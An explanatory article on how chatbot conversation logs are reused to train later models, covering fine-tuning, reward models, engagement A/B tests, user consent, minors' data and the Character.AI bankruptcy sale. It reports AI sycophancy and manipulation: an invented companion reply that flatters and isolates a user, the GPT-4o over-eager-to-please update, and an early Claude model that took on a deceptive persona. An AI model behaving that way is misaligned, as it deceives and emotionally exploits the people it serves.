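# How chatbot conversation logs feed back into model training

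## What a chat log contains and how it reaches a later model

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical model that produces text. People use some chatbots as assistants, for work and for questions. Others belong to companion apps, where users talk with a persistent character for company, romance or role-play. The companies behind both kinds keep chat logs, which are stored records of conversations. A chat log includes both sides' messages and data such as times, ratings and regenerated replies.

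Many companies build their next model partly from these logs. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated training on logs and user feedback as typical of commercial systems. The new model's conversations then become part of the next batch of logs, so whatever the company rewards in one round can carry over into the next. A log can reach a later model in five ways: as text to imitate, as a source of prompts, as a source of rewards, as a measurement used to decide which model to release, and as a public web page. Whether users have agreed to these uses depends partly on company policy.

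### One conversation as the company stores it

In an invented example, a nurse in Cork opens a companion app late one evening and writes to Ilse, a character described as a "dry-humoured lighthouse keeper". She says her shift ran long and asks what the sea is doing. Ilse reports a north wind and asks whether she has eaten. The nurse says she had toast, then adds that her sister has not phoned for two weeks and that she may skip her sister's wedding. In the next reply, Ilse suggests ringing the sister. The nurse presses the button for another answer and gets "She doesn't deserve you. I always answer, don't I?" She gives that one a thumbs-up and writes, "You always know what to say." Ilse's last message promises a story tomorrow about something the tide brought in.

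That makes six messages, one of them in two versions. Around the words, the company's server keeps something like this:

| Time | Event | Stored besides the words |
|---|---|---|
| 22:41:07 | Nurse greets Ilse | Scrambled account number, country, language, device |
| 22:41:12 | Ilse answers | Model version, character description |
| 22:43:40 | Nurse mentions her sister | Gap of 2 min 28 s since the last reply |
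| 22:43:46 | Ilse suggests ringing the sister | User asked for another answer |
| 22:44:01 | "I always answer" | Thumbs-up |
| 22:44:35 | Nurse thanks Ilse | Gap of 34 s since the last reply |
| 22:44:41 | Ilse promises a story | No answer that night; user back at 21:58 the next day |

Real logs vary in how much of this they contain. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected, then released about a million of those conversations. Each includes times, the model used, the user's country and state, a scrambled network address and some browser details, but no ratings. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the only evidence WildChat gives of what people liked is therefore whether they continued. Companion apps usually have more buttons, and what can be learned from a log depends a good deal on which buttons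 the designers included.

### Imitating the text

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to estimate which word or fragment of a word comes next. Training changes these weights. In pre-training, the first stage, a developer trains the model on web-scale text until it predicts that text well. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of answering people. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

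In supervised fine-tuning each example consists of a context $x$ and a reply $y$ for the model to imitate. Training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th fragment of the reply and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives it. The sum falls as the model gives the logged reply more probability. The nurse's log supplies three such examples, one for each reply of Ilse's that stayed on the screen, with everything before it as context. Training on them makes "I always answer" a likelier response to the next person who mentions a silent sister.

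Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 7 billion weights on raw WildChat transcripts and called the result WildLlama. On MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, WildLlama averaged 6.35, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. That is a respectable result for uncurated logs, but the replies in WildChat came from ChatGPT, a stronger model than the one being trained, whereas a company that trains on its own logs uses replies from its own earlier model.

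In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) measured how training a chatbot on its own replies affected its accuracy. The chatbot chose its replies from a list, and they scored it on how often it picked the right one out of 20. After training on 131,000 examples of people talking to people, it was right 44.7% of the time. When they added 33,000 of the bot's own replies, accuracy fell to 39.0%. When they added only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the user, it was 40.4%. The model was tiny by present standards and a modern filter would probably do better, so the size of the loss may be different today, but a model trained to imitate its own output still learns to repeat its mistakes.

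### Whose lines to imitate

Hancock and colleagues proposed imitating the user instead. Their "self-feeding chatbot" used each message it received to estimate how satisfied the person was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate exceeded 0.5, the message became a new example of what to say at that point in a conversation. Otherwise the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and later trained on predicting the answer. Adding 60,000 user messages to an initial 20,000 human examples raised accuracy from 30.3% to 35.4%. Also adding 60,000 answers to the bot's question raised it to 39.7%.

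This worked because the task was small talk between strangers, where either party could have said either line. In most chatbot use, the user and the chatbot have different roles. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *BlenderBot 3* that someone who gives a chatbot orders doesn't want to take orders from it. A model that imitated the users of a coding assistant would answer a request for code with another request for code. Companion apps fall somewhere in between. Either side could have made the remark about toast, but a model trained on the nurse's lines would greet her by talking about its own long shift and look to her for comfort.

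### Writing new replies to old prompts

A company can avoid both problems by keeping the user's messages and discarding the chatbot's. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They were training a Llama model and did not want it to copy GPT's output, so they had Llama 3.1 write new replies to the users' messages.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as applied to a product, the characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each prompt $x$ comes from recent traffic and consists of the character's description and the conversation so far. A model writes $k$ candidate replies $y_1,\dots,y_k$. A second model, called a reward model and trained to predict how good a reply is, gives each candidate a score $r(x,y_j)$. The highest-scoring candidate enters the fine-tuning set if its score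 reaches a fixed threshold. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates is called best-of-N.

The team rebuilt this set from the latest traffic for each new version of the model. Some candidates came from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta did not deploy in the product, which let the deployed 70-billion-parameter model learn from a larger one. Besides user traffic, the fine-tuning mix included conversations held by staff and contractors, safety examples, demonstrations of image generation and search, fixes for particular failures, and the data used for the original Llama 3.1.

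In the nurse's case, the prompt would end with her message about the wedding. The flattering reply would drop out of the data, and similar replies would return only if the reward model scored them highly. Her thanks are harder to reuse, because "You always know what to say" responds to a line that the new model may never write. A prompt that ends there still contains the old model's words.

Best-of-N can also shape a conversation without any training, so the model's weights stay the same. Chai Research, the maker of a companion app, has described using a reward model to score several candidate replies during a chat and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. According to Latent Space, a technology newsletter, this is why Chai's messages appear all at once instead of word by word.

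### Turning behaviour into a reward

Imitation needs a finished reply to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only a score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training then changes the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The choice of signals and the importance given to each therefore shape the model's behaviour.

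The scores can come from two sorts of reward model, and Nie and colleagues built both. For the first, annotators compared two replies to the same conversation and marked the more engaging one. The model learned to give the chosen reply $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected reply $y_r$, by lowering

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the second sort, the team used no annotators. It trained models on logged behaviour to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, for example, or tap a thumbs-up.

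"I always answer" was a success by every such measure. It earned a thumbs-up and a reply within 34 seconds, and the nurse came back the next evening. The suggestion to ring her sister counts as a failure. Behavioural rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the thing one cares about, and nothing in the table above distinguishes a reply that helped her from one that pleased her. This is a practical risk. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

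Meta's team tried five of these signals and kept two, continuation and thumbs-up, which it used to select fine-tuning examples. The annotators' comparisons provided the main reward in reinforcement learning, though many of the conversations they judged came from users. Jin and colleagues used users' follow-up messages instead of clicks. When a message asked for something different, a model rewrote the earlier reply to fit the request, and training raised the probability of the rewrite relative to the original.

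### Choosing which model ships

Imitation, regenerated replies and behavioural rewards all change a model's weights. A company can also leave the weights alone and choose between finished models based on how people use them. It usually does this with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model and others keep the old one. Nie and colleagues typically gave each group 10% of traffic and compared the groups over a week. They measured breadth, the share of periods in the week in which a user was active, averaged over users, and depth, the average amount of use among those who used the product at all. The nurse's return the next evening would count toward her group's total without anyone reading her messages.

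Over many rounds, A/B tests influence the weights of later models, although a test doesn't change any weights directly. The winning model writes the replies in the next logs, and Meta's team tested promising changes to its training recipe as well as new models. Selection for engagement (how much and how often people use the product) can therefore accumulate from version to version, even if no reward model uses engagement data.

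Companies differ in how long they are willing to wait for a result. Chai measured success by the share of new users who still sent a message on day 30. Because that takes a month and a bad model drives people away in the meantime, the company used average conversation length instead. Latent Space reports that Chai cut a 30-day feedback loop to about three hours. MiniMax, the company behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, relied on A/B tests until mid-2024. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes a problem peculiar to companions, in which long-standing users rejected even models that the company considered better, because a familiar character's voice had changed. Tests among such users therefore partly measure how used they are to the old voice.

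### Transcripts on the open web

A conversation can also reach a later model without any decision by the company that stored it. Most large chatbots let users publish a conversation through a link. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for the URL patterns of these links and recovered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. From the archived pages, the team could extract the text and a few extras, such as message times for ChatGPT and Grok, but no ratings.

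A developer's web crawler may collect anything that a research team can collect in this way. Pre-training on that text then adjusts the model's weights to predict both the user's lines and the chatbot's. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, lists web crawling and the use of data from a developer's own products as separate ways of acquiring data. A developer that never uses its own logs may still train on its chatbot's conversations by crawling them. According to a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic suspected a related effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4, which sometimes took on a deceptive persona, probably picked up from published research transcripts.

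### History: from the self-feeding chatbot to the flywheel

The self-feeding chatbot of 2019 learned from paid crowdworkers who played the part of users. In August 2022, Meta extended the idea to the public with BlenderBot 3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on a website open to adults in the United States. Shuster and colleagues put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button on each message. A thumbs-down opened a short list of reasons, after which the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. The researchers planned to retrain the model in large batches, never during a conversation. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the site collected more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, which they used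 to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

Investors were by then calling this loop a "data flywheel", in which use improves the model and the better model attracts more use. In *Investing in Character.AI*, which announced the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's stake in the companion app, Wang (2023) claimed that "the more people create and engage with characters, the better Character.AI becomes". The supporting figures, an average of two hours a day per user and 2.7 million characters created in five months, measure use but do not show that the logs had improved the model. By August 2024, Character.AI had decided to rely more on other companies' pre-trained models and put more of its own effort into post-training, according to a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced.

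Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* offers much better evidence for the second half of the loop. In A/B tests, seven of the eight models Meta deployed after the product's launch in July 2024 raised both breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and depth of engagement, by up to 19.4%. Total use also grew over the same months, though Nie and colleagues do not attribute all of that growth to the models.

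## Deciding which conversations may be used

Whether a company may train on a chat log depends on what it told the user, whether the user could refuse, whether the user is a minor, how long the company keeps the log, and what happens to the trained model if the user later deletes the log. Character.AI had to face most of these questions publicly in autumn 2026, when it went bankrupt and offered its users' chats for sale.

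### What the company told its users

People uploaded their private messages to Science of Love, an app run by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, to get an estimate of how much the other person liked them. In December 2020 the company used those messages to launch Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Lee Luda picked its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in private messages. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot within weeks.

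The company argued that users had agreed, when they logged in, to the use of their data for developing new services. But the other half of each conversation came from people who had never installed the app and had not agreed to anything. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission rejected the company's argument in April 2021, because nobody who uploads messages to a relationship app would expect them to be used in a chatbot. It imposed penalties of about 103 million won, then roughly $92,000. In June 2025, a Seoul court ordered the company to compensate some of the users who had sued.

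Broad wording is still common in privacy policies. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concluded that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all train on users' chats by default. The Stanford team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices shown there, which gave them 28 documents. They coded these by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second person reviewed each coder's work.

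OpenAI had spread its rules over at least six documents. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Under that notice, Amazon may review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models".

A privacy policy shows what a company has reserved the right to do. King and colleagues treated "may use" as "uses" unless the company had ruled it out. This is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but the policies don't show how many chats companies train on, or whether they use them as text, prompts or rewards.

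Characters in companion apps also tell users about privacy. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, Smalley (2026) reports on a court filing that quotes a Character.AI chatbot as saying, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The company's policy allowed it to disclose personal data in some cases and to transfer that data if the company was sold. Far more users will have read the chatbot's promise than the policy. A model trained to imitate such a log could also learn to repeat the promise, which is a good reason to search for lines like this before training.

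### Whether users can refuse

The six companies differed more in the options they gave users over training than in whether they trained on conversations. The table shows their policies as King and colleagues found them in May 2025, updated for a change Anthropic made that September.

| Developer | Way to refuse training | Teenagers | How long chats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | None specified | Unclear | No fixed end |
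| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | No accounts under 18 | 30 days for users who refuse training, otherwise five years |
| Google (Gemini) | Unclear | Trains on 13- to 18-year-olds who opt in | 18 months by default; three years if a reviewer has read them |
| Meta (Meta AI) | None specified | Accounts from 13, no stated exclusion from training | No fixed end |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Accounts, but no training on signed-in under-18s | Periodic deletion |
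| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Accounts from 13, no stated exclusion from training | No fixed end |

"Unclear" marks two places where the researchers' text and their summary disagree, which suggests these policies are hard to read. Business customers generally get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in.

Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the six, training on consumers' conversations only if they had switched that on. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic may now use the conversations unless the user switches the setting off, and may still process some content after that. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists chats and coding sessions "you allow us to use" among its training sources, which now include those of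 users who never changed the setting. The company revised its privacy policy again in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, those changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to its business and developer services.

Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Google announced in mid-2026 that it would train on photos and other material people upload through Search, unless they opt out. Meta, by contrast, began offering an "Incognito Chat" whose contents it does not store. Some services still ask for permission before training on anything.

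The choice of default also affects the data. If a company asks first, it gets logs only from the minority who agree, and they may not resemble its other users. If it uses logs unless people object, it gets nearly everyone's, including those of people who never learned they had a choice. King and colleagues list user feedback as a separate training source at Anthropic and Google, so a company also has to decide whether a thumbs-up from someone who has opted out lets it train on the surrounding conversation, and it should tell users before they submit a rating.

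King and colleagues did not examine Character.AI. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites the company's training disclosure, in which the company states that it trains on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. The legal website Terms.Law found no general opt-out in the company's privacy policy. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, users in the UK and the European Economic Area can switch off training in their settings, after which the company leaves their new content out. The setting comes with no promise about older chats, and users in the United States do not have it.

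### Collections that people agreed to

Researchers who publish chat logs need more explicit consent, because anyone may read the logs. Before sending their first message to ChatGPT, WildChat's users had to agree that the researchers could collect and share what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, holds a million conversations with 25 models. The conversations came from websites for trying and comparing models, where visitors had accepted terms of use that allowed publication.

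Users of Character.AI exported their own role-play chats with a browser script and donated them to PIPPA, a collection of about 26,000 conversations that Gosling and colleagues published in 2023. Of the three collections, PIPPA has the best claim to informed consent, because its donors knew what their chats contained when they handed them over, while visitors to the other sites agreed before typing anything.

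Even a donor can consent only for herself. If the nurse donated her conversations with Ilse, she would also be handing over details about her sister's silence and wedding. Donors are also unusual users. PIPPA came from role-play enthusiasts who were willing to install a script, so a company could not assume that a model trained on it would suit other users.

### Minors

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It was concerned about minors and emotionally fragile people, and noted that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for its processing at the time of the order, and had no way to check users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The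 Garante opened a separate inquiry into the training of the model behind Replika, so the fine does not settle whether Luka could lawfully train on its users' chats.

A company can exclude minors' logs only if it knows which ones they are. Anthropic bars under-18s but, as King and colleagues note, does not make people verify their age. Microsoft excludes minors who have signed in and whose age it therefore has on file, but this misses a teenager who gave a false birthday. Google asks teenagers to opt in, but the researchers point out that children cannot legally consent to such use. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, alleging that it failed to obtain parents' consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. No court has confirmed these allegations.

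### How long logs last and who reads them

King and colleagues report that all six developers appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. The longer a company keeps a chat, the more likely it is to find a use for it that neither the company nor the user had in mind at the time, as Scatter Lab did. Users who don't let Anthropic train on their chats therefore get a second benefit, because the company keeps those chats for 30 days instead of five years.

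Google and OpenAI both disclose that people review stored chats for model training. Google detaches reviewed chats from the user's account, but the chats themselves can still contain details that identify the user. King and colleagues cite reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user from what the workers showed them.

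### Why removing names is not enough

Of the six, only Microsoft described stripping names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training. If a company did this to the nurse's log, it would still describe a nurse in Cork who worked late on a particular day, whose sister had not phoned for two weeks, and who was thinking of missing that sister's wedding. Although each detail fits many people, her colleagues would recognise her at once from the combination, which fits only her. On a companion app, such details accumulate for months. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that many people do not realise how easily long, supposedly anonymous chats can identify them.

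Searching for identifiers also misses some sensitive information. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found detailed sexual preferences and drug habits that detectors of personal data do not look for.

A model can also memorise its training text. It learns a common phrase from thousands of similar cases, but it has no similar cases to draw on for a unique passage, so its weights may encode the passage itself. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it and checking its output. Some contained names and phone numbers, and some had appeared in only one document. Later work found that larger models memorise more, and that repeated text is memorised more.

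A user's exposure depends on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning on the chatbot's replies doesn't train the model to produce the user's own messages. But companion characters repeat details of users' lives, in replies like "Your sister will want you at the wedding", and the model learns to produce those replies. Pre-training on a publicly shared transcript trains the model to produce both sides of the conversation.

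Anthropic tells users that its models do not store text like a database. This is true, since nobody can look up a record in a model's weights, but a model can still reproduce particular passages. King and colleagues report that the company also trains Claude not to repeat personal data it may have picked up. This training makes disclosure less likely, but the data may remain in the model.

### Deleting a log after training

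If the nurse deletes her account a month after the company trained on her chats, the company can easily erase the stored conversation. But her message about the wedding may remain as a prompt in a fine-tuning set, paired with a new reply. Her thumbs-up has already changed a reward model that is still used to score other people's conversations, and newer logs contain replies from the chatbot trained with that reward model.

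When a user asks a company to stop using her conversation log, the cheapest option is to leave it out of the next training run, but this doesn't change the model already in use. The company can also retrain from a version of the model that predates the log, but this costs too much to do for every request. To retrain this way, it needs a record of which logs went into each model, including reward models, and into any fine-tuning sets derived from the logs.

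Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models built on personal data. Jones describes two such orders by the US Federal Trade Commission. The earlier order required Everalbum to destroy models built on biometric data from its photo app. The other, in 2022, required WW International to destroy any models built on data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. King and colleagues count three such US cases in all, none of them against a large developer of language models. The European Data Protection Board has also named deleting a model as a possible remedy for unlawful use of personal data.

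### The Character.AI sale

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it would seek to sell, license or dispose of all or nearly all of its assets, free of earlier claims. Those assets included its models, training data and users' private conversations. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile, network address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score.

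*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous". The company had revised it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer, and the Trustee wanted a record of the earlier versions and of how the company had told users about the changes. Two users of the same app may have agreed to different terms, so a company that doesn't record which version applied to each chat cannot later show what it was allowed to do with it.

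On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, but did not require one. By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

By then the chats had an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract signed on 16 November required a court order approving the transfer of chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards.

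A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected in late November. They pointed out that Character.AI had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore deletion requests and resell the chats. They asked the court to exclude children's chats, other sensitive data and the models trained on such data from any sale. *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, after the bidder disclosed that a New York investment firm was backing it.

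Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that this was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, and that under-18s' accounts and associated data would not transfer. This is a real concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. It is also unclear what happens to chats that current adults wrote when they were 16.

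It also leaves the models, which are part of the sale. The company has not announced that it will withhold any that it trained on minors' chats. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. Most of those conversations are therefore probably old enough to have gone through several rounds of training. The company may be able to trace them, because according to the states' filings, it told the proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026 and had not ruled as of 5 December.

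## Selecting and cleaning the conversations

A company with permission to train on its logs still has to choose which ones to use. A popular product generates far more conversation than a training run can handle, and much of it is repetitive, abusive or broken. The next model trains on the conversations the company keeps, so the selection affects the model's behaviour even if the reward stays the same.

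Meta has published one of the few detailed accounts of this work. *CharacterFlywheel* covers AI Studio, a product that lets anyone create a character by giving it a name, traits and instructions, and share it on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger or the web. The project began in January 2024 and built on Llama 3.1. By April 2025 the team had produced 15 versions of the model, seven of them before the public launch on 29 July 2024. Nie and colleagues say that their goal was to raise engagement, and that they also tracked safety and how well characters kept to their descriptions.

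### From a day's traffic to a training set

The pipeline starts with privacy and safety filters. Fixed rules and trained models search for identifying details, to keep them from annotators and out of training. Safety classifiers search for harmful content. Nie and colleagues do not report how often the filters miss something.

Contract workers' accounts of Meta's chats suggest that filters can often miss identifying details. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that four workers said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on other clients'. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that one of them saw personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week, and that Meta itself had sometimes placed such data alongside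 the chat. Meta told Smith that it limits what contractors see, and that some personalisation projects allow them access to certain personal information. The workers were describing chats with Meta AI, which may have gone through different filters from the character project's. A measured miss rate would help anyone judging such a pipeline, and a company can get one by having people read a random sample of the filtered logs.

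Safety filtering also removes conversations that show where the model fails. Xu and colleagues used such conversations to train the successor to BlenderBot 3. In tests on a small version of the model, general training on good and bad replies lowered the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team then took conversations in which the bot had replied unsafely, replaced its reply with a change of subject, and trained the model on the result. They also trained it not to change the subject in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%. It therefore makes more sense for a company to move its worst conversations to a separate safety set than to delete them.

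Meta's team next reduces repetition. A language model called DRAMA-1B turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The pipeline groups the prompts by embedding and discards some of those that are nearly identical. A model learns little more from ten thousand prompts like "hey, what's up" than from a few hundred. But the pruning also reduces the share of common situations in the data and increases that of unusual ones. It could also discard a prompt that matters. For example, a woman who is bored by her sister and one who is afraid of hers might write very similar messages about skipping her sister's wedding but need different replies.

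The last step adjusts the mix by stratified sampling, dividing the conversations into groups and drawing a chosen share from each. At least 10% of the samples must be first turns, where the character has yet to make an impression. No character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is. The team also controls or monitors language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, prompt difficulty, and how well the model handled the prompt. Some targets follow real traffic and others reflect what the team wants, but the team has published only the 10% and 3% limits.

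Suppose one celebrity character receives 12% of all traffic and the training set has room for 100,000 conversations. A proportional sample would include 12,000 of that character's conversations, but the cap limits them to 3,000. People who talk to the character therefore have a quarter of the influence they would otherwise have, and everyone else has slightly more.

The published list has no similar limit per user, so someone who talks to many characters every night could supply far more of the training set than someone who chats once a week. The team also chose some of its constraints for commercial reasons. It wants good first impressions, and it balances short and long conversations partly to retain "power users". The engagement goal therefore influences which conversations are selected, before any reward model scores a reply.

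### Ranking and rewriting replies

Annotators then work on some of the selected conversations. Each sees the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more possible replies. They may answer questions about a reply, choose the more engaging of two, or rewrite a poor one according to guidelines. The two questions used throughout are whether the reply refuses a harmless request and whether it relies on a stock phrase that turns up in many conversations.

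Some annotators judge logged conversations, while others chat with a character themselves and judge it turn by turn. In a separate task, annotators mildly provoke the character to see whether it stays in role. They mark replies that contradict the character's description and write a better reply if both candidate replies fail.

If the nurse's conversation with Ilse reached an annotator, the annotator might have to choose between "ring your sister" and "I always answer". The ranking would depend on which reply was more engaging, and neither standing question is about which would do the nurse more good. Guidelines can also include an explicit business goal. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a project at Alignerr, a data-labelling firm, to train AI Studio characters to contact users first. According to the guidelines, which Business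 Insider had seen, this would help to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

People often disagree about what is engaging. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies in a sample of user traffic, then trained reward models on the verdicts. For a model that scores replies one at a time, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when measured against a single annotator's verdict, but from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs. A company can therefore save money by training on single verdicts, but it needs several per pair to tell whether training worked.

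The team also discards some pairs whose replies differ greatly in length or number of emojis. Otherwise a reward model could learn to favor longer replies, which is easier than learning what makes a reply good. For the same reason, the team tracks how often phrases such as "I feel like..." appear in winning and losing replies.

### How selection alone shifts a model

For reinforcement learning, the team wanted prompts that the current model handled badly. A common method is to generate several replies to each prompt and keep the prompts whose replies have the lowest average reward score. When the team tried this, role-play and romantic prompts took up four times their normal share.

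This happens because reward models learn from comparisons, and their loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$. Adding to both scores any amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves that difference unchanged, so training does nothing to make scores comparable between prompts. In Meta's case, long conversations received systematically lower scores regardless of the quality of the reply, so selecting conversations with low average scores mostly selected long ones.

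The team switched to the spread of the scores,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(r(x,y_j)-\bar r(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the $k$ replies to prompt $x$. The unwanted $b(x)$ raises every score and the average equally, so it cancels out. A large spread means that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, which gives training something to work with.

This fixes the comparison between prompts but still favors some kinds of content. The nurse's message about the wedding could produce a wide spread of scores, because a flattering reply and a sensible one may score very differently for engagement. Small talk about toast probably wouldn't produce a wide spread. Emotionally charged messages could therefore still be overrepresented. Nie and colleagues do not report how much role-play and romance the new method selected, and their description of the training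 procedure still lists low scores as another reason to pick a prompt.

The text of the selected prompts matters too. Nie and colleagues suspected that chatbots overuse emojis because of earlier turns in the conversation, though developers often blame the reward model. To test this, they removed all emojis from what the reward model saw during scoring. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model had copied the style of earlier turns and then exaggerated it. However, excited replies tend to contain emojis and can score well even with the emojis removed, so the reward model could still have caused the increase. A comparison run with emojis also removed from the prompts would have separated the two explanations.

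The team's experience with stock phrases supports its explanation. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies and "mind blown" in about 3%. The team wrote a program to cut such phrases from the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement-learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Possessiveness or flattery in earlier turns might carry over in the same way, but a program that removes stock phrases will not find them.

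Training on recent prompts worked better than training on older ones. Starting from the same model, the team trained one version on prompts from the latest model's traffic and another on prompts from earlier models' traffic. In an A/B test, the version trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. Recent traffic is closer to on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current version of the model, so it includes more of the situations that this version's replies lead to.

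Annotators' verdicts also become outdated. A reward model trained on verdicts up to mid-October 2024 agreed with 56% of the next month's verdicts on logged conversations and 51% of those on live chats, little better than chance. After the team added the new verdicts to the training data, agreement rose to 73% and 63%.

These results give a company good reason to keep retraining on its newest logs. But those logs also contain the current model's newest habits, which the emoji experiment suggests the next model may pick up. A team that relies on recent traffic therefore has to check every batch for new habits, which engagement figures alone will not reveal.

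### Users who mislead the model

Some users try to make a chatbot misbehave. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and expected it to improve by talking to more people. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the filters, user studies and stress tests that preceded the launch. Within 24 hours of the launch, a coordinated group exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked, and Tay posted offensive words and images. Microsoft took it offline. The company did not say what the weakness was, so the case is poor evidence of how much Tay had learned from its users, although people often cite it for that.

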